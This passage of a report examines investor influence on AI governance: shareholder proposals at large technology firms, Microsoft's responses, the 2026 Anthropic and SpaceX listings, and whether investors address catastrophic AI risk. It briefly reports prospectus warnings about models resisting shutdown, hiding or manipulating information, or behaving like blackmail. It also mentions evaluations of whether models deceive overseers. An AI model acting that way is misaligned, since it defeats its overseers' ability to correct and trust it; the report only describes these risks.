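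NBIM opposed only two directors at the 2025 and 2026 meetings in its record for these companies, and neither vote was about AI. It opposed Microsoft's Satya Nadella for being both chairman and chief executive, and Meta's John Elkann over the time he could give to the job. It supported every director at Alphabet and Amazon.

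## What companies did in response

A shareholder proposal can change what a company does without winning a vote. The company may make a promise beforehand so that the filer withdraws the proposal. It may publish more before the next meeting, which gives investors less reason to support a repeat. The board may also act because it expects a larger vote next time. There is some evidence that AI proposals have had these effects, mostly at Microsoft, but other pressures usually explain the changes at least as well. Alphabet has dropped some of the commitments that investors wanted it to strengthen.

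### Negotiated withdrawals

The best evidence on withdrawn proposals comes from research on political spending and lobbying, not AI. In *Proxies for Politics*, Fisch and Robertson (2025) studied proposals from 2014 to 2023 that asked American companies to disclose these activities. They collected withdrawn and omitted proposals as well as those that reached a vote, and spoke to thirty people involved in the process. They found that settlements played a substantial role and that companies disclosed more over the period. They think the proposals "seem to be effective", but say they cannot show that the proposals caused the change.

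Settlements over AI are harder to reach because it is hard to judge whether a report on AI risk is good enough. Both sides can much more easily check whether a company has kept a promise to disclose its political donations.

The company also has to be willing to talk. According to Open MIC's *Big Tech Shareholder Proposals*, neither Amazon nor Alphabet got in touch about any of the proposals Open MIC supported in 2023, including one on Alphabet's algorithms and AI systems.

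Microsoft sometimes settles. The newsletter writer Mr. CorpGov (2026), in *Shareholder Proposals Concerning... Shareholder Proposals*, describes the company's promise to preserve filing rights through 2027 as a settlement with the National Legal and Policy Center. The group had filed the same proposal at Oracle, which put it on the ballot. Microsoft conceded little, because it only had to continue an existing practice for one more meeting. Publishing how often its AI safeguards fail would be a larger concession.

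### Microsoft's first transparency report

Microsoft published its first Responsible AI Transparency Report in May 2024, five months after a shareholder proposal for a report on AI misinformation received 21% of votes. Open MIC, which helped file the proposal, notes that the transparency report followed the vote but concedes that Microsoft did not present it as a response. Given the dates, the vote can't have prompted the transparency report.

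| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 July 2023 | Filers announce the misinformation proposal |
| 19 July 2023 | Microsoft commits to an annual AI transparency report |
| October 2023 | The board cites the coming report as a reason to oppose the proposal |
| 7 December 2023 | The proposal gets 21% |
| May 2024 | Microsoft publishes the report |
| July 2024 | The filers submit the proposal again |
| December 2024 | The proposal gets 18.7% |

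Microsoft promised the report after the shareholder proposal was filed, as Open MIC's *Microsoft Investors Demand Answers on Misinformation and Disinformation Impacts of Artificial Intelligence* (2023) shows. But the safety commitments that Microsoft and other leading AI companies were making to the White House that month seem a much stronger reason for the promise than one shareholder proposal. In *Providing further transparency on our responsible AI efforts*, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, and its chief responsible AI officer, Natasha Crampton, describe the report as a step beyond what the companies had agreed with the White House.

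The proposal may have had some effect on the report's contents. In its summary of the commitment, Microsoft (2023) promised to cover its "policies, systems, progress, and performance" on AI and did not mention misinformation. By the autumn, the board's opposing statement, reproduced by GeekWire, told shareholders that the report would cover AI-generated misinformation. Microsoft might well have included the subject anyway, with an American presidential election a year away.

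The filers found one part of the report useful. It described tests by an outside organization, NewsGuard, in which Microsoft's image generator, Designer, produced harmful content in 12% of scenarios. After Microsoft adjusted the safety settings, the figure fell to 3.6%.

Most of the report was less specific. Employees had flagged more than 300 potentially sensitive uses of Microsoft's products in 2023, but the report omitted the number that managers confirmed as problems and how often users got around the safeguards. Open MIC wanted figures that outsiders could compare from year to year, so it refiled the proposal with Arjuna Capital and the campaign group Ekō.

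Support for the proposal then fell slightly. The report probably contributed, since some European asset managers thought Microsoft's reporting had become good enough. New disclosure can therefore reduce support for a proposal without giving the filers what they asked for.

### Boards that expect a larger vote

Several AI proposals at Alphabet, Amazon and Meta have won more than 10% of the vote, and shareholders have filed the same request a year later with almost the same result. This record gives little support to Open MIC's argument that votes as low as 10% often lead a company to address an issue.

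A majority vote is harder for a board to ignore. In 2021, 78% of Microsoft's shareholders supported a proposal from Arjuna on sexual harassment claims, and the company then committed to public assessments of its processes, according to shado mag. No AI proposal at Microsoft has come close to that figure. Shareholder pressure can also disappear without any concession, as it did when support for the training-data proposal at Microsoft collapsed.

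A board that fears a large vote for a shareholder proposal can try to persuade shareholders to oppose it instead of changing the company. In 2022, Alphabet, Amazon and Meta asked SEC staff to let them exclude 28 proposals, and lost most of those cases. They made only six such requests in 2023. Open MIC suspected that they had started lobbying other investors instead, partly because a few proposals drew unusually high numbers of abstentions, but it largely acknowledges that this was a guess.

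In 2025 Microsoft told shareholders about a reporting portal before they voted on a proposal on human-rights due diligence. The portal was a real change, but publicising it may also have kept support for the proposal down.

The boards of Alphabet and Meta have much less reason to fear losing a shareholder vote because of their founders' votes. In 2024 the misinformation proposal won a majority of independent votes at Meta and, by Open MIC's count, 45.7% of them at Alphabet. At a company with one vote per share, a board facing that much support would have had to plan for a possible defeat.

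### The Israeli military's use of Microsoft's cloud

Microsoft cut off some services to an Israeli military unit, the clearest change of conduct in any of these cases. At each stage, the company said who had raised the concerns.

| Date | What Microsoft did | Who raised the concerns, according to Microsoft |
|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Reported that it had found no evidence of harm or of a breach of its terms | Employees and the public, after media reports |
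| August 2025 | Opened a second review | *The Guardian* |
| September 2025 | Disabled some cloud storage and AI services | *The Guardian* |
| June 2026 | Published a summary and planned improvements | Employees, shareholders and the public, and *The Guardian* |

The press seems to have mattered most. According to Fortune, the Associated Press had reported that the Israeli military used Microsoft's cloud to process intelligence from mass surveillance. Microsoft (2025) opened its first review in response to such reports, and its second nine days after *The Guardian* published its article, which Microsoft said contained "additional and precise allegations". In the email to staff announcing the suspension (*Update on ongoing Microsoft review*), Smith thanked the newspaper for its reporting and did not mention investors.

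Investors had probably filed their proposal on due diligence before that article appeared, because Microsoft sends out its proxy statement in October and the filing deadline is about four months earlier. But the proposal had not led to a second review by August, and Microsoft disabled the services more than two months before shareholders voted. The vote therefore can't have caused the decision, although Microsoft may have wanted to settle the matter before the meeting.

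Employees influenced Microsoft more directly than shareholders did. Smith's email opened by acknowledging that many employees cared about the subject. The campaign group No Azure for Apartheid staged repeated protests, according to Arab News' *Microsoft to tighten human rights controls following inquiry* (2026). Investor Advocates for Social Justice notes that Microsoft fired four workers who had taken part in protests in 2025, and argues that this could discourage others from reporting misuse.

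The effect of investors is most plausible in the follow-up. Microsoft's *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up* lists five areas of work:

- stricter reviews before the company signs contracts related to national security
- closer control of how employees outside the United States handle security clearances
- periodic reviews of how its policies apply when a project or a conflict changes
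- more guidance for employees on acceptable use
- more ways for employees to raise concerns

The first and third items are about due diligence, the subject of the proposal that won 26% of the vote in 2025. But the law firm Covington & Burling, which investigated for Microsoft, had suggested some of the changes. The last two items were also more a response to employees than to shareholders.

In August 2025, before any vote, Microsoft had also promised to publish its findings. A month before it did so, EFF, a digital rights group, joined Amnesty International and others in a letter demanding publication. Access Now, another signatory, complained that Microsoft had not disclosed which services it had suspended. The June summary does not name them either. The Decoder adds that nobody examined the contents of the military's data. Microsoft cites its duty to protect customers' privacy as the reason.

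Journalists and employees probably prompted the suspension. Investors may have influenced the reforms that followed. By filing again for December 2026, they have made the board defend those reforms in writing.

### Alphabet's changes in the other direction

In February 2025 Google rewrote its AI Principles. The 2018 version listed uses of AI that the company would not pursue, including weapons and surveillance that violates international norms. Google dropped the list from the new version and promised instead to act in line with widely accepted principles of international law and human rights.

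Trillium's charter proposal from eight months earlier might not have prevented Alphabet from rewriting its AI principles, even if the board had adopted it, because a duty to implement the principles doesn't bar changes to them. The Collective Impact Coalition's count of companies with published AI principles would not show the change, because Alphabet still publishes principles.

In October 2025, Alphabet's board removed civil and human rights from the audit committee's duties. SHARE complained that the company had not adequately explained the decision and that no committee was now clearly responsible for human rights risks. The board created its Risk and Compliance Committee in the same month, so the removal may have been part of a wider reorganisation. If so, the board was less hostile to human rights than the removal suggests, but SHARE's complaint would still apply unless the new committee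 had taken on the duty.

There is no evidence that Alphabet made either change in reaction to investors. Both changes show how easily a company can withdraw a voluntary commitment, because the directors needed nobody's approval. Shareholders had a chance to object in June 2026, but few supported SHARE's charter proposal. SHARE had won a similar change through private talks with Open Text, a much smaller company.

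### What research can show about cause

*Technology governance shareholder activism*, an academic study of annual-meeting documents from the top fifty technology firms, identifies shareholder proposals that aim to make technology less risky for society. These proposals grew rapidly from 2015 and made up a fifth of all shareholder proposals by 2024. Shareholders of Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft raised concerns about technologies such as AI and cloud computing, "in some cases influencing the company's behaviour". The study attributes the growth to a wider social movement that turned to shareholder meetings because it could not get laws passed in the United States.

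The count is good evidence that shareholders raise these subjects more often than they used to. It depends on judging each proposal's aim, which is easy for a request about surveillance and harder for one about political bias in chatbots. These proposals can also become a larger share of the total because other kinds have become less common.

Meeting documents are much weaker evidence of influence. They contain the request and the board's reply, but not the real reasons for what the company did next. They also leave out most proposals that filers withdrew after a deal, because companies generally print only those going to a vote. Researchers who rely on these documents will therefore miss many of the cases where influence is most likely, and could also infer influence where there was none. Microsoft, for example, promised its transparency report in July 2023, but without knowing that, a reader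 could take the report for a response to the December vote.

Newer work from Oxford offers little evidence yet of how companies responded. The Oxford Internet Institute's *Shareholder AI activism* describes a project to collect open data on AI activism at American and European technology firms and on the organisations behind it, but reports no results. It attributes the defeat of earlier proposals to the companies' unusual governance, which is correct for Alphabet and Meta but not for Microsoft. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Role of Investors in AI Governance* (2026) draws on 60 interviews and on roundtables with 62 institutional investors from 12 countries. It covers what investors could aim for and what support they would need, so it is better evidence of their intentions than of companies' responses.

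A stronger test of shareholders' influence would use the timing of annual meetings. Fioretti, Saint-Jean and Smith (2021), in *The Shared Costs of Pursuing Shareholder Values*, note that outsiders rarely observe this influence because many important decisions never go to a vote. They address this problem by using meeting dates, which companies fix in advance.

A version for AI might use a chatbot scandal that breaks in May. Companies that meet in June would have to face their shareholders almost at once, while those that meet in December would have six months for the anger to fade. If the June companies changed their products more over the next few weeks, the approaching meeting would be a likely reason, since no company chose its date with the scandal in mind. The difficulty is that there are too few companies to compare. Alphabet, Amazon and Meta all meet within a few weeks of one another,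 which leaves Microsoft as the only comparison among the four.

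## Asset owners and the stock-market listings of AI developers

Until 2026, the leading frontier developers OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were all private, so shareholder pressure could not reach them directly. Anthropic and SpaceX, which owns xAI, have since listed their shares, and pension funds objected to the terms of both offerings. OpenAI remains private.

### Why private developers were out of reach

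Rule 14a-8 applies only to companies whose shares are registered with the SEC. A private developer usually has no such shares and sends out no proxy statement in which a shareholder's proposal could appear. It can also largely choose its shareholders. Anthropic warned the public about unauthorised sales of its stock and told people to check any offer against official databases. Some investors bought exposure through special-purpose vehicles, companies set up to hold a single investment. RealClearMarkets' *With Anthropic, Do Investors Own What They Think They Own?* (2026) argues that some of these investors may have bought interests with "little enforceable connection to Anthropic at all".

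Even very large funds had little invested in AI developers. New York City's pension funds manage $330 billion, of which only about $7 million was linked to Anthropic in October 2026, according to the Chinese financial site 东方财富网's *纽约市审计长要求Anthropic推迟IPO 直到AI风险得到更好控制* (2026). Most funds could question the developers only indirectly, by asking Microsoft or Amazon, which had invested in them. The training-data proposal at Microsoft did this by citing OpenAI's conduct, but shareholders could ask Microsoft to report only on itself.

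### Where the three listings stand

SpaceX went first. It listed some time after 4 June 2026, when SOC Investment Group still called the offering "upcoming".

Anthropic (2026) announced on 1 June that it had confidentially submitted a draft prospectus, the document that describes a company to potential buyers of its shares. The public version followed on 26 October (Revell, 2026, *Anthropic files SEC paperwork as AI giant prepares for major IPO*). The offer price was $83 a share, and trading began on 19 November (EconoTimes, 2026, *GIC Plans to Stay Invested in Anthropic After Nasdaq IPO*). According to Faisal (2026, *How Three Investors Turned Early Anthropic Bets Into a 15x IPO Windfall*), the company raised $81.3 billion at a valuation of roughly $1.5 trillion, in the largest initial public offering (IPO) in history.

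OpenAI had not listed by 6 December 2026. In October, 东方财富网 reported that it was expected to do so in 2027.

### What a listing changes

The earliest change from these listings is that developers disclose their risks publicly. In the version of Anthropic's prospectus that 东方财富网 described in mid-October, risks took up about 80 of the 261 pages, compared with 48 for the business. The risks described included models that try to resist shutdown, hide or manipulate information, or behave in ways resembling blackmail. SpaceX's prospectus was narrower on some points. Gizmodo found a warning in it that xAI's chatbot, Grok, might create "potential nonconsensual or exploitative imagery" and damage the company's reputation, but nothing about philosophical opposition to AI.

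Companies list risks partly to protect themselves from lawsuits by investors who later lose money, so a long list is weak evidence that a company handles the risks well. The list also does not commit the company to any action. However, shareholders who file proposals can quote the company's own description of a danger instead of relying on press reports.

A listing also brings annual meetings and votes, but new shareholders cannot file proposals immediately. Someone who bought $25,000 of Anthropic shares on the first day of trading will not have held them for the year that Rule 14a-8 requires until 19 November 2027, and the SEC may have abolished the rule by then. An early investor might qualify sooner if its holding from before the listing counts.

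Many asset owners will become shareholders in AI developers without deciding to. *Anthropic makes stock market debut* (Revell, 2026) reports that index funds and American workplace retirement plans could soon hold the stock. New York City's funds track the Russell 3000, an index of American shares, and will own Anthropic shares automatically once the index includes the company. In Pensions Age's *Anthropic IPO could expose pension diversification ‘blind spot’*, Barry Jones of the pension adviser Isio warned that another company of this size would tie pension schemes even more closely to a small group of technology firms.

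### SOC Investment Group's letters

Before a company lists, a pension fund that owns no shares in it has no vote to use as leverage. SOC Investment Group, which later filed the proposals on AI returns, wrote instead to the regulator, the banks and the likely buyers, who could affect the offerings.

| Date in 2026 | Recipient | What SOC wanted |
|---|---|---|
| 6 May | SEC | An assessment of accounting concerns at SpaceX |
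| 4 June | Investors | Caution about the SpaceX offering |
| 16 June | SEC | Answers to questions about SpaceX's disclosures |
| 21 October | Morgan Stanley, Goldman Sachs and JPMorgan | Postponement of Anthropic's offering |
| 10 November | Prospective investors | Caution about Anthropic's offering |

The first letter was about SpaceX's finances, and the letter of 16 June was about what SpaceX had told investors. SOC says its critiques covered the companies' operations and governance. By mid-September, SOC had also directly urged Anthropic to delay its IPO, and the headline of *SOC Investment Group urges Anthropic to delay $2 trillion IPO* attributes that request to safety concerns.

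SOC argues on financial grounds that buying shares in or soon after an IPO "has historically been a losing proposition" and that AI developers struggle to make an operating profit. Anthropic's accounts lend this some support. *Anthropic unveils plans for largest stock market listing in history* (Collins, 2026) reports losses of over $80 billion for the year, but Anthropic's revenue grew 45% between the second and third quarters. On the first day of trading, investors who got shares at $83 were up 17% by the close, while anyone who bought at the opening price of $111.50 was down 13%. SOC's claim concerns long-term returns, so one day of trading is very weak evidence for or against it.

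SOC criticizes technology executives in general for super-voting shares, "pliant boards" and limits on lawsuits. These criticisms fit SpaceX's reported terms more closely than Anthropic's. SOC also notes that the developers themselves acknowledge "significant, and perhaps existential, risks to society".

These objections call for different remedies. A lower share price would compensate investors for weak finances, and a new charter could fix poor governance, but neither would make a model safer. It is unclear whether a delay would have improved safety. It would have kept $81.3 billion from a company that could use it to build more powerful models, but it would also have postponed the public reporting and annual meetings that give asset owners some oversight, while Anthropic carried on with private funding.

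SOC lists no reply from SpaceX, Anthropic or the underwriters (the banks that sell new shares to investors). Anthropic priced its shares four weeks after the letters to the underwriters and eight days after the letter to prospective buyers. SOC's advice to be cautious was hard for index funds to follow because they buy whatever the index contains.

### New York City's request to Anthropic

Mark Levine, the New York City comptroller, oversees the city's pension funds. In May 2026 his office's *AI and New York City's Fiscal Future* listed "the threat of AI itself going rogue" among the risks to residents.

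In October Levine asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to pause the offering. According to Digital Journal's *New York City pension fund asks Anthropic to delay IPO* (2026), Levine cited growing concerns about safety and security and noted that Amodei had called for a slowdown across the industry. He argued that the same caution should apply to the timing of the listing. Law360's *NYC Comptroller Urges Anthropic To Ease Risks Before IPO* reports that he wanted issues of governance, safety and the pace of development resolved first.

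New York City Comptroller Levine's financial argument for pausing Anthropic's IPO was that a catastrophic safety incident after the listing could sharply lower the share price. The Chinese news site 金融界's *纽约市主计长莱文致信Anthropic首席执行官，要求充分解决AI安全与治理问题前暂停IPO* (2026) reports that he was concerned about loss of control over AI as well as misuse.

Anthropic opened a line of communication with Levine within days of his letter, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic reaches out to NYC Comptroller ahead of its IPO* (2026), which reported no outcome. On 15 October the company also announced that METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, would get employee-level access to assess its models' risks. Levine's letter probably did not prompt this arrangement, which carried out a promise Amodei had made in September when he proposed placing outside auditors in the leading laboratories. It would also have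 been hard to negotiate in the few days after the letter.

Other asset owners had reasons to want the listing to proceed. Singapore's sovereign wealth fund, GIC, had invested before the offering and planned to keep its stake. According to Faisal, early investors including GIC made a paper gain of roughly 15 times their money.

### How the charters limit outside shareholders

The table shows who controls each company. The SpaceX column gives the terms the press reported from a confidential draft in May 2026, before the company published its prospectus.

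| | SpaceX | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| State of incorporation | Texas | Delaware | Delaware |
| Control | Elon Musk, through super-voting shares | A trust that elects most of the board; founders hold a special share | A non-profit foundation |
| Limits on lawsuits | Compulsory arbitration; Texas barriers to suits on the company's behalf | High threshold for suits to enforce the trust agreement | Terms for public shareholders not yet set |

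The office of the NYC Comptroller (2026) describes a joint letter to SpaceX on 14 May from Levine, New York State's comptroller, Thomas DiNapoli, and Marcie Frost, the head of California's public employees' pension fund. Their institutions manage more than $1 trillion. They objected that Musk's super-voting shares would never expire and that he would have an effective veto over his own dismissal as chief executive. They asked for:

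- one vote per share, or a date on which the extra votes end
- a board with a majority of independent directors and a separate chair
- no compulsory arbitration of shareholders' claims
- independent review of deals between SpaceX and Musk's other companies

Arbitration matters more now that SEC staff have stopped reviewing disputes over excluded proposals, because a filer's only remedy is to sue. If SpaceX's clause covered such disputes, a filer would have to argue in private before an arbitrator, and other shareholders might never learn of the result. SpaceX might also be able to use Texas's strict rules on who can make a proposal.

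Anthropic's main safeguard is the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees are neither employees nor investors. Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question*, explains that the charter filed in October lets the Trust elect a majority of the board, though one seat requires extra approval. The founders hold a separate "Class F" share, which probably carries the extra votes the company had planned to give them.

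Outside shareholders can sue to enforce the trust agreement only if they hold at least 10% of the relevant votes for a year and keep that stake throughout the case. The relevant votes exclude the founders' Class F share and any shares owned by the trustees. If voting power is proportional to value among the remaining shares, a 10% stake would cost about $150 billion, nearly half the assets of New York City's pension funds. Everyone who bought shares in the offering would together have only about 5%.

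Sharma notes that the restriction does not cover every kind of lawsuit. Anthropic and OpenAI are public benefit corporations, whose directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against a stated public purpose. Delaware law lets shareholders with $2 million of stock in a listed company of this type sue over whether the directors did so, and most large pension funds will easily meet that threshold. Winning would be harder, because the law protects directors who made an informed and disinterested decision. *Anthropic IPO tests AI safety promises as profits loom* (Ortutay, 2026) reports experts' view that Anthropic has wide leeway in how it measures its benefit to society.

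OpenAI's rules may change before it lists. They are based partly on an agreement it made with state attorneys general in October 2025. If OpenAI's structure lowered the price of an offering, a critic quoted by Fortune (2026) would not be surprised to see the company ask to modify that agreement.

### Two readings of Anthropic's structure

On one reading, the Trust protects safety decisions from shareholders who want quick returns. If an ordinary company delayed a model for more testing and missed its revenue target, angry investors could campaign to replace the board. At Anthropic, they could win only a minority of seats, and the directors could cite their duty to the public. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that the company's public benefit status might lead some investors to value the stock less, which implies that they take the constraint seriously.

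A pension fund that believes Anthropic is about to release a dangerous model faces the same barriers. Under the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, the chief executive and one other officer make the final judgement on whether the risk assessment and the resulting plans are adequate. They need approval from both the board and the Trust only when the case for proceeding relies heavily on the argument that Anthropic adds relatively little to the risk other developers already create. A fund that disagrees with the two executives can write letters, as Levine did, and once it qualifies it can file a non-binding proposal.

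Both readings describe the rules accurately, and which matters more depends on what shareholders want. The votes at Alphabet suggest that investors who want more caution are a minority, even among independent shareholders. If Anthropic's shareholders are similar, giving them control of the board would probably speed up releases.

That argument for keeping shareholders out of decisions relies on the trustees and the directors they choose being more careful than the market. Anthropic had promised that the Trust would elect a majority of the board, and in April 2026 it announced that directors appointed by the Trust had become the majority. When Kingston, a business ethics professor, later examined whether the Trust elects a majority, his answer was "Kinda". Sharma wants investors to ask who would prevail if management, the board and the Trust disagreed, and whether the company has set aside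 money to survive a 90-day delay.

The protection may also be weaker against investors who want speed. Fortune reported in June, while Anthropic was private, that a supermajority of its investors could terminate the Trust. If that power survived the listing, a very large bloc could remove the safeguard, and such a bloc is more likely to form over poor returns than over safety. Meanwhile, a small group of cautious funds cannot sue to enforce the trust agreement, because those lawsuits have a 10% threshold. Anthropic could lower that threshold without giving impatient shareholders more control over releases, but it would then have to defend itself against some weak claims.

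## Whether any document or proposal covers catastrophic risk

No shareholder proposal at Alphabet, Microsoft, Amazon or Meta since 2023 appears to have asked for action on catastrophic risk. Mark Levine, the New York City comptroller, has come closest among asset owners. His October 2026 letter to Anthropic gave loss of control over AI as one reason to postpone the company's listing. Most of investors' published general guidance is broad enough to cover catastrophic risk but doesn't mention it, and most proposals about a specific harm don't mention it either.

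The table grades the main texts on the four levels of coverage. None reaches the highest level, a request for action on catastrophic risk.

| Text | Wording that bears on the grade | Level |
|---|---|---|
| Levine's letter to Anthropic, 2026 | Loss of control and misuse (paraphrase) | Named in the argument |
| SOC Investment Group's AI page, 2026 | "significant, and perhaps existential, risks to society" | Named in the argument |
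| NBIM's view on responsible AI, 2023 | "particularly severe risks to people, society or business outcomes" | Broad enough |
| Railpen's voting policy | "egregious social impact" | Broad enough |
| San Francisco's voting policy | "material harm to shareholders" | Broad enough |
| Collective Impact Coalition's requests, 2024–2025 | "other pernicious outcomes" | Broad enough |
| SHARE's briefing, 2026 | "Control of technologies" | Broad enough |
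| Audit committee's charter, Alphabet, 2026 | "new unforeseen risks to the human rights of billions" | Broad enough |
| AI committee, Berkshire Hathaway, 2025 | "risks associated with the development and deployment of AI systems" | Broad enough |
| Human rights assessment, Palantir, 2026 | "actual and potential human rights impacts" | Broad enough |
| Due diligence on misuse, Microsoft, 2025 and 2026 | "customer misuse" | Broad enough, for misuse only |
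| SOC's letters on AI listings, 2026 | "operations and governance" | Broad enough at most |
| Misinformation, Alphabet, 2026 | "false information on the platform" | Silent |
| Training data, all four companies, 2024–2026 | "unethical or improper usage of external data" | Silent |
| Government use of Google's cloud, Alphabet, 2026 | "surveillance, censorship, profiling, and targeting" | Silent |
| Data protection in AI chatbots, Meta, 2026 | "data protection impact assessment" | Silent |
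| Climate targets and AI's energy use, Alphabet, 2026 | "massively growing energy demand" | Silent |
| SOC's proposals on AI returns, for 2027 | "competitive return on their invested capital" | Silent |

### Norway's fund

The view published by Norges Bank Investment Management (NBIM) is one of the hardest texts to grade. In it, Tangen and Smith Ihenacho used four phrases that would fit a document about catastrophic risk.

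| Phrase | Where it appears | Most likely meaning |
|---|---|---|
| "severe and uncharted risks" | Introduction, on companies and the people they affect | Any serious danger, including ones nobody has identified yet |
| "human values and intent" | Request for transparency | Companies should explain how their systems serve people's goals |
| "effective human oversight and control" | List of safeguards, after privacy, security and non-discrimination | A person can check or overrule the system |
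| "particularly severe risks" | Request for additional controls | Undefined; a large financial loss could count |

The phrase about values and intent closely resembles how AI researchers define alignment, the problem of getting an AI system to pursue the goals its developers intend. But NBIM asks companies only to explain how their systems align, which assumes that they do. A developer could describe its training methods at length without showing that they would still work on a much more capable model.

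The request for additional controls is the best argument for a higher grade. It covers the "development or deployment" of severely risky systems, so it could apply while a company is still training a model, whereas Railpen's policy applies only after harm has occurred. Tangen and Smith Ihenacho also want companies to evaluate "the potential consequences of system failure", which could be catastrophic for a frontier model.

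But every specific harm in the view is a present-day one. "Deception" appears twice, each time beside misinformation, so it probably means AI-generated content that fools the public, not a model that misleads its own developer. Some people who called for an international oversight body in 2023 feared a catastrophe, but NBIM doesn't mention that fear when it brings up the idea in discussing accountability and long-term value.

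The view therefore belongs at the second level. Alphabet's board could read it as a request to test whether Gemini would help someone make a biological weapon, while Meta's board could decide that its most severe risk is election manipulation and comply just as fully by adding a review of political content. NBIM may have told boards privately which it means. Its formal expectation document on consumer interests repeats the request for additional controls without defining severe risk, so it also belongs at the second level.

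### The coalition and the toolkits

The Collective Impact Coalition barely reaches the second level. Its 2022 statement asked companies to commit to ethical principles, which may or may not cover catastrophic risk. Its 2024 statement gave "unsafe" outcomes as one reason for its broader requests. The World Benchmarking Alliance's 2025 progress report lists bias, discrimination, privacy violations and "other pernicious outcomes".

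The coalition's most demanding request is for human-rights impact assessments, "especially in high-risk use cases". Human rights include the right to life, so an assessment could in principle consider mass death. But a use case is a particular application, such as facial recognition at a border crossing. An assessment organised by use case could easily miss a dangerous ability, such as planning a cyberattack, that a frontier model has before anyone has chosen a use for it.

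The coalition's working groups cover semiconductors, telecoms and social media, but not the training of frontier models. An "AI safety expert", Luca Belli, spoke to members at one of several educational sessions, whose subjects included risks and ways to reduce them, but none of the requests is specific to catastrophic risk. This seems partly deliberate, since the alliance thinks frontier models already get a large share of the attention.

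One phrase in SHARE's briefing, "Control of technologies", might refer to loss of control. Makinde and Lee list it among the factors that could affect investments across whole sectors, but it comes between intellectual property and economic productivity, so it more likely means who owns the technology. They also mention the training of frontier models, but as a source of electricity demand that could reach 16 gigawatts.

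The briefing could still lead an investor to ask about catastrophic risk indirectly. One of the ten issues it suggests raising is whether a company follows international standards, such as the Hiroshima Process code of conduct for developers of advanced AI. That code lists chemical, biological and nuclear risks, as well as the risk of models copying themselves. An investor who asked Alphabet how it complies with each item would therefore be asking about catastrophic risk, but would know that only after reading the code.

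The World Economic Forum and the Responsible Investment Association Australasia have published toolkits of their own, which the table does not grade.

### Alarming words about narrower subjects

Vancity's 2026 proposal on misinformation at Alphabet uses the most alarming language of any proposal in the table. PRI's *Report on Generative Artificial Intelligence Misinformation and Disinformation* reproduces the text, in which Vancity quoted a warning of disinformation "on a catastrophic scale" and wrote of an "existential threat".

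The first phrase comes from a *PC Magazine* reviewer of Veo 3, Google's video generator, and describes how much disinformation the tool could produce. The "existential threat" is to "generative AI technology itself". Vancity's footnote to that phrase, which ICCR (2026) also reproduces, cites an article in *The Atlantic* whose web address contains "google-ai-overview-libel". The threat is therefore presumably to a line of business, because defamation claims could make generative AI too risky to sell.

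Vancity also quotes a US senator who complained that Google's Gemma model had invented criminal allegations about her and told the company to "Shut it down until you can control it." Out of context, the quote could be mistaken for a warning about a rogue AI.

The phrase "epistemic collapse" is harder to classify. In PRI's text, it means that people find it increasingly difficult to tell what is real. A society that could no longer agree on basic facts might eventually stop functioning, which would be a catastrophe. Vancity does not take the argument that far, and its request is only about false information. Someone who thinks epistemic collapse leads to social collapse could reasonably move the proposal up to the third level, but not to the fourth.

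Alphabet's board came closer to discussing catastrophic risk than Vancity did. In its reply, the board mentioned working with Apollo Research, an evaluator known for testing whether AI models deceive the people who oversee them.

Headlines and summaries are even less reliable than the proposals. Open MIC's *'Existential Risks'* covers the 2024 misinformation proposals at Alphabet and Meta, and the accounting firm EY's advice that audit committees ask managers about matters such as accuracy, plagiarism and copyright. Bloomberg Law's *Alphabet Rejects Studying AI Risk on Human Rights, Free Speech* (2025) reports that shareholders also wanted a study of risks to "public welfare". This seems to refer to the National Legal and Policy Center's proposal, which, according to PRI's text of the 2026 version, covers such risks only where they come from misuse of outside data.

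Evidence about what savers want has the same problem. FF News reports that 45% of customers at the pension provider PensionBee supported an AFL-CIO proposal for an Amazon board committee on "AI-associated risks", which got only 10% of the vote. The proposal was specifically about risks to human rights, so neither figure measures views on catastrophic risk. Glass Lewis has a category called "societal risks", but its examples are advertising, discrimination and deepfakes.

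### Close cases among the proposals

SHARE's 2026 proposal on the audit committee's charter may have been the best chance so far to bring catastrophic risk before Alphabet's directors. In PRI's text of the proposal, SHARE warns that AI may create "new unforeseen risks" to the human rights of billions of people, which would include an AI catastrophe. But the supporting statement quotes Alphabet's list of AI risks, which includes harmful content, defamation and cybersecurity, and the committee could have covered that list without discussing anything worse.

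The request could also have covered catastrophic risk indirectly, because it asked the committee to review how Alphabet implements its policies on developing and deploying AI. One of these is Google's Frontier Safety Framework, which describes how the company handles models that could cause severe harm. But the directors would have reviewed the framework only if they considered it significant, and SHARE did not mention it, so the proposal stays at the second level. Trillium's 2024 charter proposal is also at the second level, because it asked the committee to ensure that Alphabet carried out its AI Principles, which included testing for safety.

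The broadest request went to a company outside the four. In 2025 the London investor group Tulipshare asked Berkshire Hathaway, Warren Buffett's conglomerate, to create a committee of independent directors on AI. According to PRI, the committee would cover risks across Berkshire's own operations, the companies it owns and its new investments, and could hire outside experts. PRI records 3.56% support for the proposal. Such a committee could study any danger it chose, but Tulipshare cited data leaks, privacy intrusions, business disruption and human-rights abuses as its reasons, according to The Star's *Berkshire shareholder calls for AI oversight panel* (2025).

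The 2025 shareholder proposal on human-rights due diligence at Microsoft covers only part of catastrophic risk. PRI's text of the request describes customers misusing the company's AI in ways that violate human rights, which would include using it to make a virus. The request would not cover a model that escaped its developer's control, because no customer would have misused it.

The filers' argument is about armed forces and immigration enforcement. IPJC's list of damage to Microsoft includes employee opposition, a boycott and divestment campaign, and a European data protection case. Microsoft could therefore answer the version of the proposal due for a vote on 8 December 2026 with a report on government customers.

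A Catholic congregation asked Palantir for an assessment of the "actual and potential" effects of its products on human rights. The examples in ICCR's copy of the proposal are the tracking of migrants, the use of health data and predictive policing. The proposal reaches the second level because "potential" effects could include a catastrophe. Investor Advocates for Social Justice reported that a majority of non-insider investors supported it. This suggests that a broadly worded proposal can still win support, but it is little evidence of how investors would vote on catastrophe itself.

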